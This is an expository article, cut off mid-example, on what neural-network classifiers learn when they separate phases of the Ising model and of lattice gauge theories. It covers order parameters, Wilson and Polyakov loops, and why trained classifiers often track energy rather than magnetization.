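# What neural networks learn when they classify phases of matter: order parameters and gauge-invariant observables

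## What are phases, order parameters and gauge-invariant observables?

A phase of matter is a range of conditions over which a material keeps the same qualitative behaviour. Iron, for example, can hold a permanent magnetization at room temperature and loses it above about 770 °C. The change from one behaviour to the other is a phase transition. Physicists usually tell two phases apart by an order parameter, a quantity whose average is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. For iron it is the magnetization. Finding an order parameter normally requires a good prior understanding of the material.

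Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, left that step out. They simulated simple models of magnets and related systems, labelled each simulated snapshot with its phase, and trained a neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers) to predict the label from the snapshot. The network learned to classify the snapshots without being given a formula for the energy or an order parameter. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, give two reasons for finding out which quantity such a network computes. The network may separate the phases by something quite different from what physicists use. And if nobody knows the order parameter of some material, a formula recovered from a trained network might supply it.

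Much of the work on this question uses three lattice models in which physicists already know what separates the phases, so that they can check a proposed answer.

### The Ising model and its broken symmetry

The Ising model is a stripped-down magnet. Each site of a square lattice carries a spin s, which is either +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins lower the energy by agreeing. With no external magnetic field the energy is

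H = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of nearest neighbours and the positive constant J sets the strength of the coupling. A configuration is one complete assignment of values to all the spins. A lattice of N sites has 2ᴺ of them, which for a modest 28-by-28 lattice is already about 10²³⁶.

At temperature T the model visits each configuration with the Boltzmann probability

P = exp(−H/T) / Z,

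in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. The number Z is the sum of exp(−H/T) over all configurations, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. At low temperature the exponential favours the few configurations in which nearly all spins agree. At high temperature it hardly discriminates, and the disordered configurations win by sheer number. The balance tips at the critical temperature T_c = 2J/ln(1+√2), or about 2.269J. Kramers and Wannier predicted this value in 1941 by matching an expansion for high temperatures to one for low temperatures, and Onsager's exact solution later confirmed it, as Wegner (2014) recounts in *Duality in generalized Ising models*.

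The magnetization m of a configuration is the average of all its spins, and its energy per site is H/N. If every spin points the same way, m is +1 or −1 and the energy per site is −2J, because each site has four bonds and shares each one with a neighbour. If the spins are random, both m and the energy per site are close to zero.

On a very large lattice, the size of m is non-zero below T_c and zero above it, which makes m an order parameter. The average energy is non-zero on both sides, so it is not an order parameter, but its slope against temperature, the heat capacity, diverges at T_c. Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, connect m with Landau's theory, which uses order parameters to classify transitions, and the energy with Ehrenfest's scheme, which uses jumps or divergences in the derivatives of the free energy. A network could in principle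 classify phases in either way.

Flipping every spin in a configuration leaves each product sᵢsⱼ unchanged, so the energy stays the same. This is a global symmetry, a transformation applied identically everywhere that leaves the energy unchanged. Every configuration is therefore exactly as probable as its flipped copy, whose m has the opposite sign, and the average of m is zero on any finite lattice at any temperature. This seems to conflict with the existence of magnets, which have nonzero magnetization.

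In practice, a large magnet below T_c takes too long to reach its mirror image. It would have to turn over an enormous number of spins, and the wait grows exponentially with N. For a macroscopic magnet the wait exceeds the lifetime of the universe, as Pasechnik and Šumbera (2021) point out in *Different faces of confinement*, a review of gauge theories. Mathematically, we add a weak field h that favours +1, let N go to infinity, and only then let h go to zero. The field separates a configuration from its mirror image by an energy of 2hN|m|, which for any fixed h grows without bound as N grows. So below T_c the average of m stays non-zero even after the field has gone. This is spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which the energy respects the symmetry but the state of the system does not. Simulations always have finite N, so they usually track the absolute value of m instead.

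### Spins on links

The second model came out of a question about the first. Wegner wanted to know whether the three-dimensional Ising model has a dual, meaning a partner model whose high-temperature behaviour reproduces the low-temperature behaviour of the original. It does, but the partner has an unusual energy. Its spins σ sit on the links between neighbouring sites, and they interact four at a time, around the smallest closed squares of the lattice. Such a square is a plaquette, and the same word serves for the product of the four link values around it. The energy is

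H = −J Σ σ₁σ₂σ₃σ₄,

with one term per plaquette. A plaquette has its low-energy value, +1, when an even number of its links are −1. This is the Ising gauge theory, also known as the Z₂ gauge theory after the two-element group formed by +1 and −1. It makes sense in two dimensions as well as in three.

Flipping every link that meets at a site, four of them on a square lattice, does not change the energy, because every plaquette keeps its value. For example, suppose a square with corners A, B, C and D has links AB, BC and DA equal to +1 and CD equal to −1, so that the plaquette is −1. Flipping the links at A turns AB and DA to −1, while the other two links that meet at A belong to neighbouring squares. The four values around the square are now −1, +1, −1 and −1, so their product is still −1 even though AB has changed. If we flip the links at B as well, AB returns to +1 and BC becomes −1, and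 the product is again −1.

A gauge transformation is any combination of such flips, chosen independently at each site. If ξ(x) is −1 at sites where the flip is made and +1 elsewhere, the link σ from x to y becomes ξ(x)σξ(y). A single link can change sign, but the product of the links around a closed path stays the same because each site's ξ appears in it twice and cancels. Quantities that no gauge transformation changes are called gauge-invariant. A gauge orbit is the set of all configurations that gauge transformations turn into one another, and all of them describe the same physical state.

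These orbits are large. A periodic 16-by-16 lattice has 256 sites and 512 links. There are 2²⁵⁶ ways to choose the ξ's, and flipping at every site at once changes nothing, so each configuration has 2²⁵⁵ − 1 others that are physically identical to it.

Unlike the spins in a magnet, the links in this model cannot line up to produce a magnetization, because the average of any quantity that is not gauge-invariant is zero (Elitzur's theorem). The order-of-limits argument shows why the two cases differ. Suppose we again add a weak field h that favours +1. A gauge flip at one site touches only four links, so it changes the field energy by at most 8h, however large the lattice is. As h goes to zero, this energy change goes to zero, and so does the average of each link.

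A global symmetry relates physically different states, such as a magnet pointing up and a magnet pointing down, and a large system can settle into one of them. A gauge transformation relates descriptions of the same state, so it provides no distinct states for the system to settle into. No local magnetization can therefore distinguish the phases of a gauge theory, as Zhou, Reed and Hayes (2026) stress in their survey *Lattice Gauge Theory and Wilson-Loop Confinement*. Distinguishing them requires a gauge-invariant quantity.

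### Wilson loops, and the two laws they follow

The natural candidate is the Wilson loop, the product of the link variables around a closed path. The smallest Wilson loop is the plaquette. In the Ising gauge theory, a larger loop equals the product of all the plaquettes inside it, because each interior link variable appears in two of those plaquettes and squares to one.

The phases differ in how fast the average of a Wilson loop shrinks as the loop grows. Under an area law it falls as exp(−σA), where A is the area the loop encloses and σ is now a constant, the string tension. Under a perimeter law it falls only as exp(−αP), where P is the loop's length and α is another constant. The two-dimensional Ising gauge theory shows the area law in its simplest form. *Learning of Statistical Field Theories* (2025) describes this model as technically trivial, since its plaquettes fluctuate independently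 of one another. Each plaquette averages tanh(J/T), so on a large lattice a loop around A plaquettes averages tanh(J/T) to the power A. At T = J, a single plaquette averages 0.76, a 2-by-2 loop 0.34 and a 4-by-4 loop 0.013. If the average followed a perimeter law from the 2-by-2 loop onwards, the 4-by-4 loop would average about 0.11.

Physicists use the words "confined" and "deconfined" for these laws because a rectangular loop, with one side a distance R and the other a time, describes two opposite charges that appear, stay R apart for that time and annihilate. The loop's average decays at a rate set by the energy of the pair. Under an area law, this energy grows in proportion to R, so the charges are confined because separating them completely would take unlimited energy. Under a perimeter law, the energy levels off and the charges can separate. Zhou and colleagues note that the distinction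 is sharp only in theories without matter particles that carry the relevant charge. Otherwise, pairs of these particles appear and screen the two charges, and very large loops follow a perimeter law even in a theory that confines. None of the three models here contains such matter.

The three-dimensional Ising gauge theory has both phases. *Dynamic scaling of topological ordering in classical systems* (Xu, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2017) gives the transition temperature as 1.313346J, with a perimeter law below it and an area law above. *Wilson Loops in Finite Abelian Lattice Gauge Theories* (Forsström, Lenells and Viklund, 2020) proves that in four dimensions, at low temperatures where such theories are deconfined, the average of a long Wilson loop with few corners is close to an exponential in its number of links.

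The two-dimensional version orders only at exactly zero temperature, where every plaquette is +1 and so is every loop that can shrink to a point. At any higher temperature, an area law holds. There is no transition at a finite temperature, so a classifier of the two-dimensional model can only be separating zero-temperature configurations from warm ones.

On a periodic lattice, which closes on itself like the surface of a doughnut, a loop can wind all the way round. Such a loop can be +1 or −1 even at zero temperature, when every plaquette is +1. Loops can wind in two directions, so the zero-temperature configurations fall into four gauge orbits, and inspecting small patches cannot distinguish them. This is an example of topological order, which no local order parameter detects and which appears only in non-local quantities such as loops.

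### SU(2) matrices and the Polyakov loop

The third model is closer to particle physics. The theory of quarks and gluons places a 3-by-3 matrix from the group SU(3) on each link of a four-dimensional lattice. Its smaller relative uses SU(2), the group of 2-by-2 unitary matrices with determinant one. Four real numbers describe such a matrix,

U = a·1 + i(bσ₁ + cσ₂ + dσ₃), with a² + b² + c² + d² = 1,

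where 1 is the identity matrix and σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are the Pauli matrices, three fixed matrices with zero trace. The trace of U is therefore 2a.

Gauge transformations follow the same pattern as before. Choose an SU(2) matrix Ω at every site, independently, and change the link from x to its neighbour y by

U → Ω(x) U Ω(y)†,

where † denotes the conjugate transpose, which for these matrices is the inverse. Along a path the Ω's cancel at every intermediate site. A closed path keeps one Ω at its starting point and one Ω† at its end, and taking the trace removes those as well. That is why a Wilson loop of matrices includes a trace. A configuration has probability exp(−S)/Z with the action

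S = −(β/2) Σ tr U_p,

where U_p is the matrix product around a plaquette, taken against the arrows on two of the sides. The coupling β equals 4/g², with g the strength of the interaction.

Three of the lattice's four directions are spatial, and the fourth is a periodic "Euclidean" time, a mathematical device that turns a quantum theory at finite temperature into a statistical model. The temperature is the inverse of the lattice's extent in the time direction. When the number of time steps is fixed, a larger β makes the lattice finer, which shortens this extent and raises the temperature.

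Because time is periodic, a path can start at a point in space, run straight through all the time steps and close on itself. The trace of the product along it is the Polyakov loop. With only two time steps, and subscripts 0 and 1 for the two time-direction links at that point, it comes to

L = tr(U₀U₁) = 2(a₀a₁ − b₀b₁ − c₀c₁ − d₀d₁).

Its average is proportional to exp(−F/T), where F is the free energy of adding one isolated charge to the system. If the average is zero, F is infinite, so no charge can exist alone and the theory confines. In the deconfined phase, at high temperature, the average is non-zero.

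This makes the Polyakov loop an order parameter for centre symmetry. The centre of a group consists of the elements that commute with all the others, which in SU(2) are just 1 and −1. The symmetry transformation multiplies every time-direction link between two successive time steps by −1. Each plaquette contains none or two of these links, so the action stays the same. An ordinary Wilson loop contains an even number of them and is also unchanged, but a Polyakov loop contains one and changes sign.

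On a finite lattice the average is then zero for the same reason the average magnetization is, and the symmetry can break spontaneously as it does in a magnet. Wetzel and Scherzer note that one can treat the Polyakov loops at different points in space as Ising spins, disordered in the confined phase and mostly of one sign in the deconfined phase. Unlike in a magnet, the ordered phase is the hot one. Physicists had long taken an unbroken centre symmetry as a sign of confinement, and *A probabilistic mechanism for quark confinement* (2020) proves that it implies confinement in lattice gauge theories.

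A centre transformation is a global symmetry, although it resembles a gauge transformation in that it multiplies links by group elements and leaves every plaquette unchanged. It reverses the sign of every Polyakov loop, which no gauge transformation can do because the loop is a trace around a closed path. Since the symmetry is global, Elitzur's theorem does not rule out its breaking spontaneously.

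### How to train a phase classifier

The set-up is much the same for all three models. Researchers first draw sample configurations by Monte Carlo simulation, because 10²³⁶ configurations are too many to list. In the common Metropolis version, the computer proposes a small random change, such as flipping one spin. It accepts the change if the energy falls, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(−ΔH/T), where ΔH is the increase in energy. After enough steps, configurations appear with their Boltzmann probabilities. Wetzel and Scherzer, for example, generated 55,000 Ising configurations on a 28-by-28 lattice, at eleven evenly spaced temperatures from 0 to 5 in units of J.

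The labels require no extra work, because whoever ran the simulation knows its temperature. One can label everything below T_c as ordered and everything above it as disordered, or avoid assuming a value for T_c and train only on configurations from deep inside each phase. Wetzel and Scherzer did the latter for the Ising model, training below T = 1.6 and above T = 2.9.

The network turns a configuration into a single number ξ, the latent prediction, through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. A final step, the sigmoid, squeezes ξ into a probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−ξ)) that the configuration belongs to, say, the ordered phase. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy,

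C = −(1/n) Σ [y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)],

an average over n training configurations, with label y = 1 for the ordered phase and y = 0 for the disordered one. A network that always answers one half scores ln 2, about 0.693. Confident correct answers bring the score towards zero, and a confident mistake costs a great deal.

To locate the transition, one feeds the trained network new configurations from the temperatures in between and averages P at each temperature. The estimate of T_c is the temperature where this average crosses one half. Carrasquilla and Melko used two output units, one per phase, and took the temperature where their averages cross, which gives the same estimate if the two outputs sum to one. On a finite lattice P changes gradually, so the estimate shifts somewhat with system size.

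The cross-entropy depends only on the labels and the predicted probabilities. A typical Ising configuration at T = 1 is almost fully aligned and one at T = 4 is far more disordered, so |m| and the energy per site both tell them apart, and the loss has no term that distinguishes between these two quantities. For gauge fields, the labels and the loss also don't indicate which configurations are physically the same, and ten thousand training configurations are a tiny fraction of even one orbit of 2²⁵⁵ members.

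## What does a network trained on Ising configurations compute?

The network that Carrasquilla and Melko trained on the Ising model had one input per spin and a single hidden layer of 100 sigmoid units. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum of all the spins, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the sigmoid. The output units then do the same with the 100 hidden values. The layout does not indicate which spins are neighbours. After training on configurations from temperatures above and below T_c, the network classified 94% of new configurations correctly on a 10-by-10 lattice, and up to 99% on a 40-by-40 lattice, where m fluctuates less from one configuration to the next.

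Carrasquilla and Melko then gave the same network, without retraining, configurations from a triangular lattice. Each spin there has six neighbours instead of four, and the transition happens at a higher temperature. On a lattice with side L = 30, the two outputs crossed at T = 3.63581J. The exact transition temperature for an infinite lattice is 4J/ln 3, or about 3.640957J, so the estimate was 0.14% too low.

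This suggests that the network computes something that marks the transition on both lattices. The magnetization is one candidate, and the average product of two neighbouring spins is another. At the critical temperature, that product is about 0.71 on the square lattice and 0.67 on the triangular one, so a classifier that applied a single threshold to it would also estimate both critical temperatures fairly closely.

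The network did about as well on an antiferromagnet, in which the energy is lower when neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. The ordered phase is a checkerboard of up and down spins, and m is close to zero in both phases. For a fully connected network, this is nearly the same problem as before. If we reverse the sign of every weight attached to a black square of the checkerboard, a unit that computed m now computes the staggered magnetization, the order parameter of the antiferromagnet.

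### A classifier built by hand

To show that the magnetization is enough, Carrasquilla and Melko wrote down a small network whose weights they chose themselves. It has three hidden perceptrons, which are units that output 1 if their total input is positive and 0 otherwise. The total inputs are

- up unit: (m − ε)/(1 + ε)
- down unit: (−m − ε)/(1 + ε)
- not-down unit: (m + ε)/(1 + ε)

The only free parameter is ε, a number between 0 and 1. Every spin has weight 1/(N(1 + ε)) in the up and not-down units and −1/(N(1 + ε)) in the down unit. The biases are −ε/(1 + ε) for the up and down units and +ε/(1 + ε) for the not-down unit.

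Two more perceptrons with zero bias serve as outputs. The ordered output weights the up, down and not-down units by 2, 1 and −1, and the disordered output weights them by −2, −2 and 1. With ε = 0.2, three values of m give the following results.

| m | Up unit | Down unit | Not-down unit | Ordered output | Disordered output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.17, so 1 | −0.50, so 0 | 0.50, so 1 | 2 − 1 = 1, so on | −2 + 1 = −1, so off | ordered |
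| 0 | −0.17, so 0 | −0.17, so 0 | 0.17, so 1 | −1, so off | 1, so on | disordered |
| −0.4 | −0.50, so 0 | 0.17, so 1 | −0.17, so 0 | 1, so on | −2, so off | ordered |

The network therefore classifies a configuration as ordered whenever |m| exceeds ε. The outputs have no bias, so the not-down unit has to switch on the disordered output when m is near zero and the up and down units are both off.

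This model contains no information about either critical temperature, yet it put the triangular transition at 3.63403J, within 0.2% of the exact value. It can do this because the magnetization drops so steeply. On an infinite square lattice below T_c,

|m| = (1 − 1/sinh⁴(2J/T))^(1/8).

On an infinite lattice, the spontaneous magnetization per spin is still 0.7 at T = 2.242J and 0.5 at T = 2.267J, and it reaches zero at 2.269J, so any threshold up to 0.7 would locate the transition to within about 1.2%. On a finite lattice the drop is more gradual, and the choice of threshold matters more.

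### Hidden units after training

The hand-built network shows what a classifier could do, so Carrasquilla and Melko also trained a network with three sigmoid units, starting from random weights, on the L = 30 lattice. They plotted each unit's total input against each configuration's magnetization m. After training, the total inputs were approximately linear functions of m, as in the hand-built network.

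The weights need not be equal for this to happen. If w̄ is the average of a unit's weights wⱼ, the weighted sum splits into

Σ wⱼsⱼ = N w̄ m + Σ (wⱼ − w̄)sⱼ.

The last term vanishes when all the spins agree, and when they are random its typical size grows only as the square root of N. On a 32-by-32 lattice, the average weight is multiplied by 1,024 in an aligned configuration, while the spread of the weights is multiplied by about 32 in a random one. A slight preference for one sign among the weights is therefore enough to make the sum larger in magnitude for aligned configurations than for random ones.

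Suchsland and Wessel (2018), in *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks*, found such weights. They trained a network with four hidden units on 50,000 configurations of a 32-by-32 lattice and reached 98% accuracy. The weights looked like featureless noise with a small bias towards plus or minus, and all four total inputs were close to linear in m. One unit switched on for configurations that were mostly down, and two for configurations that were mostly up. The fourth, a mirror image of the hand-built not-down unit, switched on for configurations that were either disordered or mostly down.

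A straight line on such a plot shows only a correlation. In ordinary configurations |m| and the energy change together, so a quantity that follows one will roughly follow the other. Suchsland and Wessel had a better test, because this relation fails in some configurations. In a simulation that flips one spin at a time, a cold lattice can get stuck with two large domains, one up and one down, separated by straight walls. Half the spins are then up and half down, so m is about zero. On a periodic 32-by-32 lattice, two straight walls break only 64 bonds, so the energy per site is −1.875J, close to the minimum of −2J.

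Their training configurations contained no such walls, because they generated them with an algorithm that flips whole clusters of spins at once. When they gave the trained network cold configurations with walls, it misclassified all of them. A classifier with a threshold on the energy would have classified them correctly, so this is strong evidence that this network used m.

Not every Ising classifier computes the magnetization alone. When Suchsland and Wessel included domain walls in the training data, the hidden units of a 16-unit network followed a mixture of energy and magnetization. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) chose training data and a convolutional network to favour the energy, and every neuron in the final layer tracked the energy almost perfectly.

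### Why the answer has to be an even function of m

A configuration S and its flipped copy −S are equally probable at every temperature, so they are equally likely to carry the label "ordered". The best possible prediction is therefore the same for both. If that prediction depends on the configuration only through the magnetization m, it must be an even function of m, such as |m| or m², and cannot be m itself.

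This rules out a classifier with a single linear unit, whatever its weights. Such a unit has the latent prediction

ξ(S) = Σ wⱼsⱼ + b.

Flipping all the spins changes the sign of the sum but not the bias b, so ξ(S) + ξ(−S) = 2b. A linear unit classifies an ordered configuration and its flipped copy correctly only if ξ is positive for both, which requires b > 0. For a disordered configuration and its copy, ξ must be negative for both, which requires b < 0. In one of the two phases, the unit therefore misclassifies at least one member of every pair. If the data contain both phases equally often, its accuracy can't exceed 75%.

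A hidden layer solves this problem. One unit can respond to positive m and another to negative m, and the output can classify the configuration as ordered when either unit responds.

Ponte and Melko (2017), in *Kernel methods for interpretable machine learning of order parameters*, tested the same point with a simpler classifier, the support vector machine. It finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. The linear version had to separate configurations with m near 0 from those with m near +1 or −1 using one flat boundary. Its accuracy did not improve on larger lattices, and its coefficients showed no structure. The quadratic version uses products of two spins, which don't change when every spin is flipped. It reached about 97% accuracy at L = 40 and needed only a few dozen training configurations to do well.

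A further advantage is that one can read off what the quadratic machine computes. Its decision function is

d(S) = Σ Cₓ sₐsₐ₊ₓ + b,

where the sum runs over all sites a and all separations x. If Cₓ is the same for every separation, the sum is proportional to (Σ sₐ)², and therefore to m². Ponte and Melko found very nearly this when the training penalized large coefficients strongly. When they relaxed the penalty, the machine instead computed the squared magnetization of the region around each spin and added up these local values. The two versions classified almost equally well, so accuracy alone would not have shown which one the machine had learned.

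### Two hidden units are enough

Kim and Kim (2018), in *Smallest neural network to learn the Ising criticality*, asked how small a network could be and still identify the transition. They began with 50 hidden units and added a penalty on large weights. When the penalty was strong enough, each hidden unit's weights became nearly uniform and positive, nearly uniform and negative, or close to zero. The units in the first two groups computed m or −m.

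This structure faded when Kim and Kim weakened the penalty. The networks classified about 95% of configurations correctly at every penalty strength, so accuracy did not distinguish them. But when moved to the triangular lattice, the networks trained with a weaker penalty gave inconsistent estimates of the critical temperature.

They then built a network with only two hidden units,

h₊ = f(m − μ) and h₋ = f(−m − μ),

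where f is the sigmoid, and with the latent prediction

ξ = 4Λ(h₊ + h₋) − 2Λ.

Training adjusts only μ and Λ. Replacing m by −m swaps the two hidden units and leaves ξ unchanged, so the network is even in m by construction. Kim and Kim note that the earlier three-perceptron model lacks this symmetry. It gives the same answers for m and −m, but its hidden layer responds differently to up and down spins.

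A short expansion shows what the two units compute together. If μ = ln 3 and m = 0, each hidden unit outputs 1/4, and ξ is exactly zero. For small m, and for μ close to ln 3, the terms linear in m cancel between the two units, which leaves

ξ ≈ (3/8)Λ[m² − 4(μ − ln 3)].

This is m² minus a threshold, multiplied by a steepness. It is the same quantity that Ponte and Melko's quadratic machine found.

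Kim and Kim also minimized the cross-entropy to derive how the two parameters should depend on lattice size. At the critical temperature, the typical |m| on a lattice of side L shrinks as L^(−1/8), so the threshold on m² should shrink as L^(−1/4), and Λ should grow as L^(1/4) to compensate. The trained parameters approached both laws as the lattices grew.

A network with two hidden units gave an estimate for T_c of 2.267J ± 0.001J. Carrasquilla and Melko had obtained 2.266J ± 0.002J with 100 units. The exact value is 2.269J.

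The scaling law also explains why a network trained on the square lattice works on the triangular one. The two lattices belong to the same universality class, so quantities such as m follow the same power laws near the transition. A threshold that shrinks at the right rate on one lattice therefore does so on the other. The two-unit network, trained on square lattices, gave a transition temperature of about 3.637J for the triangular lattice.

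In three dimensions the exponent is about 0.518 instead of 0.125, so a network trained in two dimensions should fail to transfer. Kim and Kim applied the two-dimensional network to cubic lattices and estimated a critical temperature of 4.4695J, about 1% below the accepted value. A clearer sign of failure was that the output curves for different lattice sizes no longer crossed at a common temperature, although they should cross at a critical point. When Kim and Kim put in the three-dimensional exponent by hand, the crossing returned and the estimate became 4.51152J, in excellent agreement with earlier simulations.

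Kim and Kim fixed the weights of the two-unit network so that it could compute only functions of the magnetization m. Its success shows that m is sufficient to classify the phases, so Wetzel and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe it as verifying that a neural network learns the magnetization. The evidence that training leads to m comes from the 50-unit networks, whose weights were free.

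### Correlation probing: limiting what the network can combine

Reading the weights works when a network has one hidden layer and each unit computes a plain weighted sum. In a deeper network, the first layer's outputs pass through several more non-linear steps, and the weights no longer have an obvious meaning. Wetzel and Scherzer instead restricted which spins a network could combine, tightening the restriction until performance dropped. They then worked out what the most restricted network that still performed well could compute.

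Their correlation-probing network has three parts. A local network takes a small patch of the lattice and turns it into a number, using the same weights for every patch. An averaging layer takes the mean of these numbers over the whole lattice, which discards all information about position. A prediction network turns that mean into the latent prediction ξ and then into a probability. Written as a formula, the output is

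P(S) = F(average of f over all patches),

where f is the function that the local network computes and F is the function that the prediction network computes, including the final sigmoid. Training determines both. The size of the patch is the receptive field, and the experimenter sets it.

Wetzel and Scherzer started with a receptive field that covered the whole 28-by-28 lattice, which makes the network an ordinary convolutional one, and then reduced the field step by step. The loss is cross-entropy, and the baseline is a classifier that always outputs one half.

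| Receptive field | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 0.00062 | 0.0232 |
| 1 × 2 | 0.00013 | 0.00000012 |
| 1 × 1 | 0.2015 | 0.1886 |
| Baseline | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |

Performance stayed high for patches as small as two neighbouring spins. It fell sharply when the patch shrank to a single spin, although the single-spin network still did much better than guessing. The 28-by-28 network had a higher validation loss than the two-spin network, even though it can represent everything the two-spin network can. Its training loss was much lower than its validation loss, which suggests that it partly overfitted the training set.

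### What a single-spin network can compute

When the patch is a single spin, f is a function of one variable s. Wetzel and Scherzer expand it in a Taylor series,

f(s) = f₀ + f₁s + f₂s² + f₃s³ + …

Because s is either +1 or −1, its even powers equal 1 and its odd powers equal s, so the series reduces to A + Bs, where A and B are constants. Averaging over the lattice gives A + Bm. The prediction network can absorb the constants, so the output depends only on m, however many layers the local network has.

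The algebra does not determine which function of m it is. For that, Wetzel and Scherzer plotted ξ against |m| for all their configurations. The points fell on a straight line, so

P(S) ≈ sigmoid(w|m| + b).

The absolute magnetization |m| is an even function of m, as the spin-flip symmetry requires. The prediction network used rectified units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two of these units are enough to form |m|, since |m| = max(0, m) + max(0, −m).

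The single-spin network had to use m because its architecture excluded everything else, but the plot shows that training found the correct even function of m. The loss shows that m carries much, but not all, of the information needed to tell the phases apart in these data.

### What a two-spin network can compute

For a patch of two neighbours, the same simplification leaves four terms:

f(sᵢ, sⱼ) = A + Bsᵢ + Csⱼ + Dsᵢsⱼ.

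The average over the lattice then contains a constant, two terms that are essentially the magnetization, and D times the average product of neighbouring spins. This network can therefore use the magnetization, the neighbour product or a mixture of the two.

Wetzel and Scherzer argue that the product of neighbouring spins must dominate in the two-spin network, because the single-spin network already had access to the magnetization and did far worse. Their plots support this, since the two-spin network's latent prediction was linear in the average neighbour product and showed no such relation to |m|.

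The spin-flip symmetry supports the same conclusion. Flipping every spin reverses the sign of the B and C terms and leaves the product unchanged. If ξ is a linear function of the average, as the plot indicates, it can be even only if the magnetization terms cancel. The product is already even, so the network needs neither an absolute value nor a pair of opposed units to make it even.

The two-spin patches all lay along one direction of the lattice. The lattice looks the same in both directions, so Wetzel and Scherzer extended the sum to all nearest neighbours. This turns the quantity into

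Q(S) = (1/N) Σ sᵢsⱼ,

which in units of J is minus the energy per site. Their conclusion is that one network classifies by the magnetization and the other by the energy. The extension is reasonable for averages over many configurations, but in a single configuration the two directions can differ. Two straight vertical walls, for example, break horizontal bonds and leave every vertical bond intact.

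The estimated transition temperatures are too imprecise to decide between the two quantities. Wetzel and Scherzer simulated temperatures 0.5 apart, in units of J, so they could only place the transition at 2.5 ± 0.5 with the single-spin network and 2.25 ± 0.25 with the two-spin network.

The two-spin network shows that the neighbour product is enough to separate the phases almost perfectly. The unrestricted 28-by-28 network could have used that product or one of many other combinations of spins that work equally well, and the loss table doesn't show which. Wetzel and Scherzer also applied the method to SU(2) gauge fields, where they recovered the Polyakov loop.

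### From a Taylor series to an exact expansion

Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026), in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, extended the argument to patches of any shape and corrected what they call a minor theoretical error in the original derivation. They replaced the Taylor series with a Boolean Fourier expansion, which holds exactly for any function of variables that take only the values +1 and −1. For one spin it is easy to check by hand. The function has just two values, f(1) and f(−1), and the line

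f(s) = [f(1) + f(−1)]/2 + s[f(1) − f(−1)]/2

passes through both. No assumption about smoothness is necessary.

For larger patches, the averaged output is always a weighted sum of spin correlators, which are lattice averages of products of spins in a fixed pattern. Only patterns that fit inside the patch can appear. Linear regression can then find the weights. The number of patterns grows from 400 for a 3-by-3 patch to 57,856 for a 4-by-4 patch, so the full decomposition is practical only for small patches.

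The network TetrisCNN runs several local networks, or branches, side by side, each with a patch of a different shape. Training penalizes the output of each branch, more heavily for larger patches, so a branch stays active only if it improves the classification enough to outweigh its penalty. Training thus selects the smallest patches that are sufficient, whereas Wetzel and Scherzer shrank a single receptive field by hand.

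Cybiński and colleagues applied this to measurements from a laboratory version of the Ising model, an 8-by-8 array of atoms in which two atomic states represent spin up and spin down. The network classified 99.14% of the validation snapshots correctly, and only the single-site branch remained. Its output was −4.626m + 0.954, and the decision boundary was at m = 0.387.

This rule is linear in m, which spin-flip symmetry would rule out in the ordinary Ising model. The experiment lacks this symmetry because every atom starts in the same state, and a laser whose settings change during the run acts partly like a magnetic field that favours one direction. The snapshots therefore don't come in equally probable flipped pairs, and a single threshold on m can separate the two classes.

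The threshold also did not mark the phase transition that a physicist would probably have looked for. The atoms repel one another, so their ordered phase is a checkerboard, with the staggered magnetization as its order parameter. Cybiński and colleagues had set the labels using several automatic methods for finding transitions, which agreed on a time of 1.1 microseconds into the experiment. The uniform magnetization changes quickly at that point because the atoms are leaving their initial state. The checkerboard order appears later, and none of the methods detected it. The formula recovered from the network revealed this mismatch, which the 99% accuracy alone would not have done.

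## Why do classifiers often learn the energy instead of the order parameter?

In Wetzel and Scherzer's experiments, the two-spin network, which could compute the energy, reached a far lower loss than the single-spin network, which could compute only the magnetization. This can be expected whenever the configurations come from an equilibrium simulation, because the labels depend only on the temperature, and the energy contains all the information a configuration holds about the temperature.

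### The best possible prediction

Suppose a configuration S turns up n₁ times in the training data with the label "ordered" and n₀ times with the label "disordered". Its contribution to the cross-entropy is proportional to

−n₁ ln P(S) − n₀ ln(1 − P(S)),

which is smallest when P(S) = n₁/(n₁ + n₀). Arnold and Schäfer (2022), in *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors*, use this fact to write down the best prediction without training a network. With unlimited data and equally many configurations from each class, it is

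P(S) = p₁(S) / [p₁(S) + p₀(S)],

where p₁(S) and p₀(S) are the probabilities of drawing S from the ordered and the disordered class.

Take the simplest case first, with one temperature per class. Write K for the inverse temperature J/T and E for the energy of S in units of J. The two probabilities are then exp(−K₁E)/Z₁ and exp(−K₀E)/Z₀. The latent prediction ξ is the logarithm of their ratio:

ξ = −(K₁ − K₀)E + ln(Z₀/Z₁).

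A configuration's probability at a given temperature depends only on its energy. Two configurations with the same energy are equally probable at every temperature, so knowing which one appeared doesn't help predict the temperature. The energy is therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information the configuration holds about the temperature. The magnetization is informative on its own, but it adds nothing once the energy is known.

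Real training sets mix many temperatures in each class. In that case

p₁(S) = Σ wₖ exp(−KₖE)/Zₖ,

where the sum runs over the temperatures in the ordered class and wₖ is the fraction of the class drawn at each one. The formula for p₀ has the same form. Both sums still depend on S only through E. Arnold and Schäfer prove that the best predictions and the lowest possible loss stay the same if one replaces every configuration by its energy.

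With many temperatures, ξ is no longer linear in E. Its slope at each energy is the average K of the disordered class minus the average K of the ordered class, with each temperature weighted by its contribution at that energy. Every ordered K is larger than every disordered K, so the slope is always negative. The best classifier is therefore a single threshold on the energy.

The same reasoning applies beyond magnets. In the SU(2) theory, for example, the coupling β multiplies a sum over plaquettes, so that sum is a sufficient statistic for β when only β varies.

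### Four spins on a ring

A ring of four Ising spins is small enough to work out by hand. It has four bonds and 16 configurations. Suppose the ordered class comes from K = 1 and the disordered class from K = 0.1, with equal numbers from each. The normalizing sum is

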